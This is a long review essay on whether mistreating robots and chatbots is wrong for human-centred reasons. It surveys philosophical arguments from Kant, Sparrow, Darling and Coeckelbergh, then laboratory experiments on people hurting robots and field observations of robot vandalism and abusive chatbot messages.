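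Flattery replies that people's moral reactions depend more on how a thing behaves than on what they believe about it. He cites the viewers of the Boston Dynamics video and the people at Darling's workshop, who were uncomfortable even though they knew the robots couldn't suffer. He adds that people don't have time to deliberate about every encounter, so they rely on these reactions, and blunting them would be dangerous.

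Researchers writing in The Conversation (2019) question comparing robots with fiction. A robot that struggles, staggers, tries to flee and asks bystanders for help might prompt pity or cruelty in a way that no character in a book does. They mention Janet, a robot in the comedy series *The Good Place*, who begs people not to switch her off. When they draw back, she reminds them that she can't feel anything or die, then begs again.

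Flattery is probably right that people react to robots without believing that the robots suffer. But Sweeney doesn't deny this, since the cinema audience in her own example cries. They disagree about how people change over time, and Flattery's examples are all of people who had little chance to get used to hurting robots. Someone who beats a whimpering robot every evening might learn to ignore whimpering. He might instead learn to tell a robot's whimpering from the real thing, as parents learn to tell a child's playful screams from frightened ones. In that case he would treat people no worse than before. Flattery complains that Sweeney's central claims are empirical and that she doesn't discuss this, but his own argument also needs evidence about what people learn.

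### What the act represents

A person who mistreats a robot may also be acting out the mistreatment of a human being. In *Robots, rape, and representation*, Sparrow (2017) discusses a realistic female sex robot that can refuse consent. Sparrow says that, strictly speaking, nobody can rape such a machine or even have sex with it, because sex requires another person and the robot isn't one. But a man who ignores its refusal is acting out the rape of a woman. Sparrow argues that designing robots for this purpose would be unethical, because the representation may increase the rate of real rape, expresses disrespect for women and demonstrates a serious defect of character.

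Sparrow says the rape of a robot can work as "an advertisement for real rape" only if it refers to real rape. Flattery develops this remark into a general objection, which Sparrow doesn't press. If mistreating robots affects how we treat people only when the act represents mistreating people, then a man who thinks of robots as appliances can smash them without affecting how he treats people.

Flattery replies that if the man doesn't represent people to himself at all, he will probably still react to the robot's cries, as viewers reacted to the kicked robot dog, so representation seems unnecessary. If he does represent people, but unconsciously, because the robot looks like a person, then he meets the condition even if he believes he doesn't.

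Flattery's reply is too quick to dismiss the case of a man who mistreats a robot without representing anybody. Sparrow's remark is about whether treating robots badly changes how someone treats people. Flattery answers with cases in which people react to robots, but these don't show that anyone's later conduct changed. So Sparrow may be right that the robot's treatment has to represent the treatment of someone, and if so, the indirect argument applies to considerably fewer cases. It wouldn't apply to the engineer who kicked the robot dog to test its balance, since he presumably wasn't representing anything, even though viewers saw a man kicking a dog.

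It can also be hard to say what an act represents. Sex with a robot that says neither yes nor no might represent sex with a woman who hasn't consented, or with one who consents without saying so. Sparrow points out that the second reading risks implying that women are always available. But nobody thinks a man rapes a sex toy, which may differ from the robot only in shape. Designing a robot that always consents would avoid representing rape, but Sparrow thinks it might be unethical because of what it expresses about women's sexuality.

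### Robots as family members

Carruthers thought that torturing a cat reveals a person's character mainly because Western families treat pets as honorary members and use animals in moral teaching. His account would therefore apply to robots if people gave them a similar place in their lives.

A few people already treat robots somewhat like pets. After Sony announced in 2014 that it would stop supporting older AIBO robot dogs, some owners in Japan held funerals for them, according to *Social Robots and Society*. In Washington, people made a memorial for Steve, a security robot that fell into a fountain. If someone grew up with an AIBO that his parents treated as a member of the family and then took a hammer to it, he might well be showing the same cruelty that Carruthers thinks a Londoner shows by torturing a cat. But most people have never lived with a robot like that.

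Parents use toys to teach children how to behave. Sweeney remarks that she could legally teach her child to destroy all of their teddies, but that it wouldn't be good parenting. Sparrow notes that some educational uses of robot pets seem to be based on the assumption that looking after one makes a child better at looking after a real pet. If many parents bought robots for this purpose and told their children off for hitting the robots, cruelty to a robot could become a sign that someone's upbringing had gone wrong, but only because parents had adopted the practice. Carruthers' account explains why people should respect such a practice once it exists, but gives them little reason to start one.

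Carruthers's example of Astrid, the woman alone in a rocket, leaves the case of robots unsettled. Suppose she had taken a robot dog instead of a cat, and had thrown darts at it while it whimpered. Carruthers sees nothing wrong with her throwing darts at the *Mona Lisa*, so the question is whether the robot is more like the painting or the cat. He would have to ask whether someone who responds readily to human suffering could ignore the whimpering. Flattery would expect this to be difficult for her, while Sweeney would expect it to be easy.

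Humanoid robots fit Carruthers' theory better than robot dogs do. He objected to Astrid's cutting up her grandfather's corpse partly because a corpse, unlike a cat, is an image of a person, and so is a robot that looks like a woman. Carruthers could reply that no culture has customs for robots like those for honouring the dead. But people understand what it means to burn someone in effigy without having any ancient custom about straw.

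### Cruelty without a victim

In Sparrow's version of the expressive claim, someone who enjoys "torturing" a robot already displays a vice, whatever they do next, because virtues and vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies. Yet he denies that kindness to a robot displays a virtue. Wang and colleagues found no support for this asymmetry in most people's judgments.

Sparrow offers two reasons for treating vice and virtue differently. People think attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, even if the attempt was hopeless, because the would-be killer's motive is clear. They don't think a failed attempt to help is nearly as good as actual help, and if the attempt was hopeless, they may even doubt that the helper cared. Nobody can hurt or help a robot that feels nothing, and Sparrow thinks this detracts much more from kindness toward the robot than from cruelty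 toward it.

Sparrow's other reason comes from Aristotle, who held that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding what is good for human beings and how the world works. A wise person knows that a robot can't benefit from a pat on the head. Cruelty doesn't require this wisdom. Sparrow allows that someone who winces when a man kicks a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs, and that someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a dog may show real kindness to it.

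In an earlier paper, *The march of the robot dogs*, Sparrow argued that sentimentality about robot pets violates a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately. Kant thought people owed it to themselves to be kind to animals, but Sparrow uses the same sort of duty as a reason against becoming fond of a machine.

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that vice requires practical wisdom too, because someone who wants to harm a robot has to know where it is vulnerable. That seems true of anyone who wants to harm a robot effectively, but Sparrow can answer that an incompetent torturer is still cruel. In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald deny that robots have rights but think people must still give them moral consideration, because relationships with robots offer people opportunities to develop virtues. Sparrow accepts that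 someone could become kind by practising on a robot, and denies only that the practice is itself kindness.

Sparrow's comparison with attempted murder is less convincing than it looks. A man who shoots at an empty bed has attempted murder if he believes his enemy is asleep in it, but he has only damaged the bed if he knows it is empty. Someone who beats a robot knowing that it feels nothing is like the man who knows the bed is empty, because he isn't trying to hurt anyone.

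If such a person is cruel, it must be because of what he enjoys imagining. Sparrow can accept this, since he thinks it is unethical to enjoy representations of unethical behaviour. But then he has to condemn many people who don't seem cruel. Sweeney describes children who find it hilarious to fling the character in a skateboarding game at a wall, and suggests they may simply love slapstick. Sparrow's view also seems to condemn consenting adults who act out a rape with each other, and not everyone will accept that conclusion.

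An act can't be cruel to something that can't suffer, but it can still be the act of a cruel person. The man who beats a robot is cruel if he enjoys the thought of making something suffer and uses the robot's cries to help him imagine it. The children with the skateboarder are probably not doing this, and neither is an engineer testing a robot's balance. Onlookers often won't know what a person is imagining, so this would be a poor basis for a law. We can still criticise someone whose motives are clear, such as a man who says he bought the robot because he likes to hear it beg.

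### Protecting robots for their own sake

Some critics think the indirect argument does too little for robots. David Gunkel, who has written extensively on robot rights, considers Darling's view anthropocentric because she wants to protect robots for our sake. John-Stewart Gordon says the argument's "great weakness" is that it gives the robot itself no moral claim. Flattery replies to both, as he does to the complaint about "second-order rights", that the argument starts by denying that robots have moral status.

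The same complaint was persuasive against Kant because a tortured kitten is obviously in pain, but it is much less persuasive when applied to a machine that feels nothing. Gunkel needs another reason to think a robot could have a claim, and he and Coeckelbergh look for that reason in people's relationships with robots.

Philosophers usually decide whether something has moral status by asking whether it has a property such as sentience. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel object that philosophers disagree about which properties matter, and that nobody can directly observe another mind to check for them. In *Towards a social-relational approach*, part of a 2010 paper on robot rights, Coeckelbergh proposes considering the features a robot appears to have within a particular relationship and society.

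Coeckelbergh later combined this approach with Kant's example of the old dog. He argues that a robot has "indirect moral standing" if it meets any one of four conditions:

- Other people would regard someone who mistreated it as a bad person or a danger to humans.
- Its user has become attached to it.
- It takes part with people in some worthwhile activity that ought to continue.
- Its user seriously doubts whether it has moral standing.

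He compares the robot in the third case to a blind person's dog. The owner's need for the dog is reason enough not to harm it, whatever other reasons there are. A user's need for a robot and attachment to it are also good reasons not to harm the robot, but they concern what we owe the user. According to *Social Robots and Society*, the philosopher Vincent Müller thinks someone who mistreats a robot may wrong its owner, but can no more wrong the robot than he can wrong a pencil or a toaster. Coeckelbergh could accept most of this, since he calls the robot's standing indirect.

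The condition about other people's opinions is less convincing. If the neighbours think a man who beats his robot is wicked, they presumably have a reason, and that reason is what matters. If they have none, it is hard to see why their disapproval should protect the robot. Coeckelbergh denies that his approach allows every opinion to count. He says societies learn from moral experience, as they did when they came to treat dogs better. But much of what people learned about dogs was that their suffering matters, and suffering is the sort of property he wants to set aside.

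### Whether concern for robots diverts care from people

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, worries that people will treat robots too well. She argued in 2010 that robots should be "slaves", meaning property with no rights. As Flattery summarises her argument, treating robots like people dehumanizes real people and diverts care and resources that should go to them.

Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk also want ethicists to focus on human welfare. A summary of their work by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares attachment to a care robot with attachment to a nice espresso machine or an heirloom. These things can mean a great deal to their owners, but nobody concludes that they need rights. *Debunking Robot Rights* adds that powerful corporations are already building robots that harm people, and that premature talk of robot rights could make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

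Kant thought that people who show sympathy to animals will have more of it for one another. Bryson predicts almost the opposite for robots, that care given to them leaves less for people. Darling's comparison with parents who have a second child is a fair reply if Bryson means affection, but not if she means money or a nurse's time, which run out. Sweeney's example is PARO, a robot baby seal that care workers use as a companion for people with dementia because a live pet would carry ethical risks. She fears that laws protecting robots would hold back such work.

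The worry about accountability applies mainly to proposals that treat robots as persons. If a law banned beating robots because the habit makes people dangerous to others, the manufacturer would remain just as responsible for a robot that injured someone. But Darling calls such protections "second-order rights", and a company's lawyers might well use the word "rights" to argue that the company is less responsible.

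### If a machine might be sentient

Sweeney says in a footnote that the case for robot rights would need to be reassessed if people came to believe that robots might feel pain. It is hard to know when that belief would be justified. DeGrazia, in *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022), bases moral status on having interests and treats how to find out whether a robot has them as a separate problem.

Danaher proposes a behavioural test for moral status. We can't observe another being's sentience directly, so our best evidence that a person or a dog is sentient is how they behave. If a robot behaves as a sentient animal does, and nothing else in its behaviour counts against this, we should treat it as having moral status. He doesn't claim that today's robots pass it. Carissa Véliz holds that machines without feelings are "moral zombies" to which nobody can owe anything, however they behave.

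Danaher's test is hard to apply to machines designed to seem alive. A Pleo whimpers because of a tilt sensor and a program, which is surely a reason to doubt that it is in pain. The same problem arises with language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. After impressive conversations with Google's LaMDA model, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, announced that it was sentient. According to *Social Robots and Society*, some commentators thought his transcripts showed only how easily such systems can confuse people. The philosopher David Chalmers nevertheless takes seriously the possibility that large language models will one day become conscious.

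Coeckelbergh thinks doubt about a robot's moral standing is itself a reason for caution, because people have made terrible mistakes about the standing of animals and of other human beings. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that a robot dog feels a kick as much as a real dog does. Kicking it a hundred times would do as much expected harm as kicking a real dog once. This reason to stop would remain even if the person kicking the robot owned it and was alone with it.

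Doubt about sentience would also change Sparrow's argument. A man who beats a robot that may be in pain is like someone who shoots at a bed that may have a person in it. Someone who treats it gently isn't necessarily confused about how the world works, so his kindness could be a virtue.

It would also undermine Flattery's advice to make robots seem as little sentient as possible. That advice is sensible if robots certainly feel nothing, but if they might feel pain, removing their cries could hide it. According to *Social Robots and Society*, Danaher thinks it isn't necessarily a problem for a robot to seem to have a capacity it lacks, but it is a serious problem for it to hide one it has. Bryson's advice would be safer, since she thinks designers should avoid making robots that their owners could have obligations to.

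We might also misjudge what would harm a sentient robot. Sparrow observes that robots won't reproduce or bond sexually, so we have no reason to assume that sex would matter to them as it does to people. Forcing sex on a sentient robot would still violate its autonomy, but might be no worse for the robot than theft. Likewise, a robot that learned to plead from human examples might care about something different from what it pleads for.

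For Kant, whether we had duties to a robot would depend on whether it could reason and act on moral principles. A robot that could do this might have moral status even if it felt nothing. Pain alone would not create a duty to a robot, just as it does not create one to a dog.

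## Laboratory studies of how people respond when robots are hurt

The indirect robot argument depends on robots provoking moral reactions even in people who know the machines feel nothing. Participants in Darling's Pleo workshop seemed to react that way, but she had no comparison group. Since 2005, researchers have studied the question under more controlled conditions, either by asking people to hurt a robot or by having them watch someone else do it.

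### Shocks and hammers

An early experiment suggested that people have few scruples about hurting robots. Bartneck, Chioke and colleagues (2005), in *Robot Abuse*, repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study with a robot as the victim. Milgram's volunteers had to teach word pairs to a "student" and give him a stronger electric shock after every mistake. The student was an actor who received no shocks but pretended to be in growing pain and begged the volunteer to stop.

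In the new version, 20 students and employees of the Technical University of Eindhoven each sat facing a robot on a table. The experimenter told them that the robot's learning program was sensitive to electricity, and that they must raise the shock by 15 volts after each of its mistakes. As the voltage rose, the robot's arms shook harder and a synthesized voice pleaded, "Please, please stop." If volunteers wanted to quit, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue. All 20 went to the maximum of 450 volts.

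Only 40 per cent of Milgram's volunteers obeyed to the end in his third experiment, "Proximity", in which the student was in the same room. In his better-known versions the student sat in another room, and about 65 per cent obeyed to the end. Proximity is the fairer comparison, since the robot was on the table, but it also makes the gap between robot and human look larger.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Bartneck and colleagues did not randomly assign volunteers to shock a robot or a person. They compared their results with figures Milgram had collected from Americans in the 1960s, and some participants in Eindhoven may have heard of his study and guessed that the shocks were fake. The result does fit one from Mel Slater's team, who used a virtual character as the student. *Exploring the abuse of robots* (Bartneck and Hu, 2008) reports that 17 of Slater's 20 participants gave the highest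 shock.

Because everyone in Eindhoven reached the maximum, the experiment couldn't show how much further they would have gone. Bartneck and Hu therefore asked 25 design students to "kill" a robot with a hammer. The robots were small toys that crawled toward light. Fourteen students got one that followed a flashlight well, and 11 got one that kept veering to one side because its sensors were badly adjusted. After three minutes, a computer announced that the robot hadn't become intelligent enough, and the experimenter told the student to kill it so that it wouldn't pass on its genes.

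All 25 robots ended up damaged. Students hit the clumsy ones about three times as often as the clever ones, which may have been because they were more reluctant to hurt something that seemed more alive, or because they thought the clever robots cost more. Counting blows is a poor way to measure cruelty, because one heavy blow can do more damage than many taps, and a student might strike hard to get it over with quickly. Bartneck and Hu had wanted to time how long students hesitated, but their video camera failed to record sound for most of them.

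Several students were unhappy about what they had done. One said, "I didn't like to kill the poor boy," and another called the task inhumane. Almost everyone in the usable recordings giggled or laughed, much as one of Milgram's volunteers had when he thought he was hurting a man. But one participant in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, a later study whose organisers stopped people before they struck, had been looking forward to breaking a robot that was supposed to be hard to break.

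How a robot behaves also affects whether people will switch it off. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, cite earlier experiments in which people were less willing to switch off a robot that had seemed agreeable and intelligent.

### Films of a tortured dinosaur

The obedience study measured what people did but gave only informal evidence of what they felt. The psychologist Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten studied feelings more directly by showing 40 volunteers films of a Pleo, the same toy dinosaur Darling used. The robot purred and babbled when stroked, and cried and choked when abused. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, the abuse made viewers physically agitated, and they reported negative feelings afterwards.

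Choking noises are unpleasant even if the listener doesn't pity whatever is making them, so agitation alone doesn't show sympathy. In a second experiment, fourteen people had their brains scanned while they watched the robot films and, for comparison, films of a person receiving affection or abuse. They responded similarly to affection toward the robot and toward the person. But their brain responses and the feelings they described were both stronger when the person was abused than when the robot was, as Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026) report in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*.

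Tolj and colleagues also describe work by Mattiassi, who compared reactions to seven victims: a human, a cat, three kinds of robot, a smartphone and a Rubik's cube. People reported the most empathy for the cat, a moderate amount for humanlike and animal-like robots, and little or none for machine-like robots and ordinary objects. This complicates extending Kant's argument from dogs to robots unchanged. If cruelty hardens people by making them suppress a reaction, a robot that provokes a weaker reaction should harden them less.

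Some of these studies may not have measured empathy. Empathy, as Tolj and colleagues use the term, means sharing a feeling that one sees in another, while sympathy means feeling sorrow or concern for the other. An earlier study by Riek asked people how sorry they felt for the victim, which measures sympathy. This makes Riek's study more relevant to Kant, who thought cruelty to animals would dull sympathy.

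### A toy insect called Frank

In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked people to strike a simple robot, a toy insect, and recorded how long they hesitated, the measure that Bartneck and Hu had lost. They varied how lifelike the robot's movement was and whether the robot came with a story. They also measured each participant's general level of empathy.

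Darling and colleagues found that people with more empathic concern hesitated longer, and that this link was stronger when the robot had a story. In an interview for *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (Lalji, 2015), Darling said that highly empathetic people hadn't much cared about the object until it had the name Frank and a backstory.

Surprise or puzzlement could make people pause before striking, but that doesn't readily explain why empathetic people paused longer. The study therefore gives some support to a modest version of the diagnostic claim. Someone who smashes Frank without hesitating probably has less empathic concern than someone who can't bring the mallet down. This is far from showing that people who strike readily are a danger to anyone. People who hesitate may also still strike, as the giggling students with the hammer did.

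### Robots that cry

In experiments at Radboud University in the Netherlands, Marieke Wieringa and her colleagues asked people to shake a robot violently. The robot either did nothing or made pitiful sounds and showed other signs of pain. The university's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* reports that people felt guiltier about mistreating a robot that seemed distressed and were less willing to shake it again.

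In one test, participants could shorten a boring task by shaking the robot for longer. Most had no trouble shaking a silent robot, but when it made pitiful sounds they chose the boring task. This is better evidence of reluctance than a questionnaire, because people gave up a few minutes of their time to spare the robot. The university's account doesn't say how many people took part or how large the difference was, so it is hard to judge how reliable the result is.

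Like Hartzog, with his example of the coughing vacuum cleaner, Wieringa fears companies will exploit people's pity, and she wants governments to regulate when machines may express emotions. But most of her participants thought robots should react realistically to mistreatment, to signal that violence isn't acceptable. Flattery, by contrast, wants designers to remove such reactions where they can.

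In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024) studied what people believe about a robot that someone hurts. They ran two preregistered online experiments, with 429 and 677 participants, using short stories about a robot named George. In one version, a Dr Richardson looks after George and oils its circuits. In the other, he repeatedly stabs a scalpel into its sensors. Half the participants read that George could detect and show emotions, and the others read that it had no emotional abilities.

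Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that George could feel pain. The average was well below the midpoint in every group, so people mostly didn't believe it. In the second experiment, readers of the stories about an emotional George averaged 2.7 if Dr Richardson stabbed it and 2.1 if he didn't. Across all the stories, the stabbing had a small effect (d was about 0.2 in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second). Telling people that George could show emotions made a larger difference.

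People tend to attribute more mind to something when they see it harmed, an effect psychologists call the "harm-made mind". The theory is that people expect a wrong to have a victim, so when they see someone behaving cruelly, they tend to credit the target with a capacity to suffer. In *Seeing the mind of robots*, Küster and Swiderska (2020) showed 253 people images of robotic and human avatars and similarly found that viewers attributed more mind to those with visible injuries.

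Wieringa and colleagues also found an effect in the opposite direction. Among people who gave George the same score for pain, those who had read about the stabbing credited it with slightly less of a mind overall. One possible explanation is that people react automatically to a victim and then discount that reaction, reasoning that the victim is only a robot. Participants had plenty of time to do this, but the experiments didn't test whether they did.

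The stabbing had a much larger effect on what people thought of Dr Richardson. Participants rated him as far less kind and helpful if he hurt the robot, with a d of about 1.5 in the first experiment and 1.1 in the second. Part of the first result may be a reaction to his spite toward a person rather than to the harm to a robot, because in that story he stabs George out of envy of the man who built it. In the second story he built George himself and is bored with maintaining it, and people still judged him harshly.

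People who doubt that George feels anything therefore still think badly of a man who stabs it. Sparrow and Darling would agree with them. But the experiments show only that people infer a bad character from the act. Someone would have to study how people like Dr Richardson treat others to find out whether that inference is right.

### Humanlike robots

Yang and colleagues recruited 201 people online and randomly assigned each to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person breaks the legs off a six-legged "spider" robot one by one. In another, people kick and push a simple two-legged robot until it falls over. In the third, people hit, shove and taunt a humanoid robot. Viewers then reported their feelings, and software analysed their faces through their webcams.

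| Average response | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How human the robot seemed | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Reported anger | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Reported guilt | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The difference in anger between the spider and either of the others is a medium effect (d ≈ 0.6). The results for guilt are weaker, and only the two-legged robot clearly differed from the spider. The two-legged robot also drew angry expressions most often, but the average was 0.42 per viewer, so most of its viewers showed none.

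Yang and colleagues had wondered whether the "uncanny valley", the unease people often feel about things that look almost human, would make viewers less protective. It didn't seem to, since viewers found the two-legged robot the creepiest but were as angry on its behalf as on the humanoid's.

They conclude that humanlike features drive people's wish to protect robots, but the videos don't isolate those features. The person breaking the spider's legs works methodically, and several viewers thought this was a test of whether the robot could still walk. The people in the other two videos laugh as they knock the robots about. Viewers may have been angry about the bullying, and might have been just as angry if the same people had laughed while kicking the spider. A cleaner experiment would have one person do the same thing to each robot.

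*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) evidently analyses the same 201 people as the first paper, since the ages and anger scores match exactly. It therefore adds detail but doesn't independently confirm the earlier results. It divides participants by whether they put more weight on care and fairness or on loyalty, authority and purity. The two groups didn't clearly differ in how angry they were, but they explained their views differently.

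Some of their written answers resemble the philosophers' arguments. One viewer thought that anyone who wants to treat a robot badly probably wants to treat people badly too, which is the diagnostic claim. Another saw a "slippery slope" from mistreating humanlike objects to mistreating living things, which is the brutalization claim. A third called bullying a robot "disrespectful to your own character/soul", which is close to Kant's idea of a duty to oneself. These answers suggest that the arguments seem natural to people, but they don't show whether the arguments are true.

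Most viewers of the spider video thought property law gave enough protection. Among people who watched the more humanlike robots and gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, about 40 per cent wanted some form of legal protection. Darling found much less support at her workshop, where most people thought such a law would be ridiculous.

Outside the laboratory, a robot's shape may matter less than these results suggest. Tolj and colleagues used six computer models to classify 103,413 comments on YouTube videos of people abusing robots. Reactions were mostly negative whether the robot was humanoid, animal-like or a delivery cart, and the differences between types were tiny. Commenters wrote "poor Austin" about a delivery robot that looks like a cooler on wheels, though Austin, like Frank, had a name.

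The comments are a rough measure. The researchers told three of the models to count jokes about robots taking revenge as negative, along with expressions of pity. However, in the 27,427 comments on which all six models agreed, negative comments mostly expressed sympathy. People who comment on such a video may also feel more strongly than those who don't.

### Bystanders

Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*, tested whether people would step in to defend a robot. Each of 48 participants did a memory task beside a young man who seemed to be another participant but was working for the researchers. A small toy robot called Cozmo sat with them. Whenever the man made a mistake, he vented his frustration on Cozmo, first by insulting it and later by shaking it and knocking it over.

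Most participants intervened, for widely varying reasons. Someone might stop a stranger from knocking over a toy simply because it belongs to the laboratory. People felt more distress when Cozmo shut down for 15 seconds than when it acted sad or angry, perhaps because they thought the man had broken it. Participants were more likely to say they had intervened if Cozmo had earlier responded happily or sadly to their answers, but more likely to physically move it if it had ignored them. With only about eight people in each of the six versions of the experiment, such differences could easily be due to chance.

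Watching abuse can also make it seem more acceptable. *Witnessing robot mistreatment* (Gong, 2025) reports two experiments, in which 200 and 320 participants watched videos of a customer dealing with a service robot. Seeing the customer mistreat the robot made participants think such behaviour was more permissible, which was associated with a stronger intention to be rude themselves. It also made them see the robot as more of a victim and feel more empathy for it, which was associated with a stronger intention to be helpful. A humanlike robot drew more empathy and less rudeness. People who cared more about being moral were less inclined to copy the customer.

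Robotics & Automation News, in its report on the study, divides bystanders into those who copy the aggressor and those who feel sorry for the robot. The experiments don't show that these are separate groups, because the same person could feel sorry for a robot and conclude that being rude to it is normal.

Gong's result supports part of Levy's worry about children who see their parents hit a robot, since seeing mistreatment makes it seem more permissible. Gong told Robotics & Automation News that this "may spill over" into how customers treat human staff, but that is conjecture. The experiments measured what people said they intended to do, not how they treated anyone.

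### Feeling sorry and doing it anyway

These results seem to conflict. People pity robots, defend them and think badly of those who hurt them, yet every volunteer in Eindhoven gave a pleading robot the maximum shock. A difference in moral judgment doesn't explain why they went further than Milgram's volunteers. In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed people 16 video clips of identical abuse of a human or a robot, and found no significant difference in how immoral they thought it was. This suggests that any difference in judgment is much smaller than the difference in the obedience studies, though it doesn't prove that people judge the two equally.

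Who else was in the room explains much of the conflict between these results. In Eindhoven, the experimenter stayed and told people to continue. In Tan's experiment, the experimenter deliberately left so that her authority wouldn't affect participants, and most took the robot's side. Wieringa's participants could choose between the robot and a boring task, and most spared the robot if it cried. Bartneck and colleagues say their volunteers felt compassion for the robot, but the experimenter's urging always overcame it.

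Milgram's volunteers also suffered while they obeyed, so distress doesn't reliably stop people from hurting human beings either. But the robot in Eindhoven was probably easier to hurt than a human student. Rosenthal-von der Pütten found that people react less strongly to the abuse of a robot than to the abuse of a person. Volunteers who felt uneasy or pitied the robot could also tell themselves that a machine feels no pain, and so see less reason to refuse.

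Robots can therefore provoke moral reactions in people who don't believe that robots suffer. But the indirect robot argument also depends on the claim that people who keep suppressing those reactions will treat other people worse. None of these experiments tested that claim, because none followed people who regularly hurt robots to see how they treated other people.

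## Observed abuse of robots and chatbots outside the laboratory

In most of the laboratory studies, a researcher asked people to hurt a robot or showed them someone else doing it. Many of those people might never have touched the robot otherwise. To learn how often and why people abuse machines of their own accord, researchers have to watch what happens in public places or read what people type to chatbots.

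### Children in an Osaka shopping mall

For *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues sent a remotely operated robot, Robovie 2, around a shopping complex in Osaka. It politely asked anyone in its way to step aside, and if they didn't, it went in the opposite direction. Some children blocked its path on purpose. According to Darling's IEEE Spectrum article, *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, their behaviour often escalated, and sometimes they hit, kicked or shook the robot. One called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child pounded its head with a bottle.

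The abuse happened mainly when children were in groups with no adults nearby. Brščić and colleagues therefore programmed the robot to estimate its risk of abuse from how long an encounter had lasted, how crowded the area was, and whether the people around it were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a crowd or a tall person. The children may have waited for adults to leave because they knew they would get into trouble, but this doesn't show that they thought they were being cruel, since they would also get into trouble for breaking a shop window.

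Over 13 days, Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues obtained usable interviews from 23 children aged five to nine whose abuse of the robot had gone as far as touching it. Most of the children said they were curious about how the robot would react, or that they enjoyed abusing it. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74 per cent called the robot human-like and only 13 per cent called it machine-like. Half thought their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for it.

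This last answer weakens Sweeney's objection to the indirect robot argument, at least for young children. She argues that kicking robots only gets people used to kicking things they believe can't feel. But about half of these children apparently believed the robot could feel and kicked it anyway, which makes them much more like the boy in Hogarth's engravings than like an engineer testing a robot's balance.

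I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, though. Half of 23 is about a dozen children, and a child who has just been caught misbehaving may say whatever the adult seems to expect. Nomura's team also interviewed only abusers. Children who left the robot alone may have been even more likely to think it could suffer, which may be why they left it alone.

Most of Wieringa's participants wanted robots to react realistically to mistreatment, but in Osaka the robot's reactions were part of what attracted the children. Their curiosity is a problem for designers, because a robot that cries when kicked might make an adult stop but encourage a bored young child to kick it again.

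### hitchBOT and the delivery robots

Adults attack robots too. hitchBOT, a Canadian robot, travelled thousands of miles by asking strangers for lifts. In 2015 vandals, apparently adults, destroyed it and left it at the side of the road, as Business Insider's *Japanese researchers watch as a gang of children beats up their robot* reports. Its destruction drew widespread public sympathy. Many people had helped hitchBOT, but a single attack was enough to end its journey, so its destruction is weak evidence of how common such attacks are.

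It is also hard to tell how common the sympathy is. Many commenters pitied Spot, the robot dog in the Boston Dynamics video, but most viewers presumably never commented. The comments do show that a kick can upset people even when the kicker has a sensible purpose.

Food delivery robots now operate in many American cities. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes several attacks on them from the previous year. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded it, and a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men knocked a robot over and slammed it on the pavement, and their video of the attack drew nearly 2.5 million views. Byrne (2026), in *Why a pink potato-like robot is wheeling around Philadelphia*, reports on an artist who built a friendlier robot for a city where people have kicked robots,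 covered them in graffiti and decapitated them.

News stories don't show how often robots are attacked, because reporters don't cover uneventful deliveries. Even if reports of attacks are increasing, that may only mean that there are more robots on the streets. Briefly's *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism* gives a second-hand figure for one company, Kiwibot. About 1,600 of its first 80,000 campus deliveries, or 2 per cent, involved vandalism. The robots finished these deliveries, so most of the damage was probably slight. The figure comes from university campuses and may not apply to places such as downtown Los Angeles at night.

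The attackers' motives vary widely. The men in Sacramento captioned their video "Protecting the world from AI". They may have been joking, but some people do object to what the robots stand for or to the data they collect. In October 2026, Philadelphia police arrested a 78-year-old retired professor who regularly stood in front of delivery robots (Sottile, 2026, *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*). A count of obstructions would include her along with the children in Osaka, though her actions don't seem cruel.

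A case in Los Angeles seems closer to the kind of cruelty Kant had in mind. A passer-by helped a fallen robot back onto its wheels, and three hours later he found a man kicking it. When the passer-by tried to stop him, the man crouched, looked into the robot's LED eyes, told it "You suck" and kicked it again. He talked to the robot as if it could take offence, so he may have been treating it as a victim, whereas someone who smashes a robot to protest against a company need not be suppressing any pity for it. The Business Times describes the man as "tottering", however, so he may simply have been drunk.

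### Abusive messages to chatbots

Conversations with chatbots leave a written record, which makes abuse easier to count. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models. The conversations, from April to August 2023, came from a public demonstration and a website where people compare chatbots. Zeng and colleagues searched the users' messages for phrases typical of insults, threats and attempts to override the chatbot's rules. They also used the results of OpenAI's software for detecting toxic content.

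At least one of these methods flagged about 5 per cent of the users' messages, but many were false alarms. When Zeng and colleagues had another language model check a sample, only 30 per cent of the supposed insults were genuine. They then combined the phrase-search results with only the moderation flags for harassment and hate. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.9 per cent of messages.

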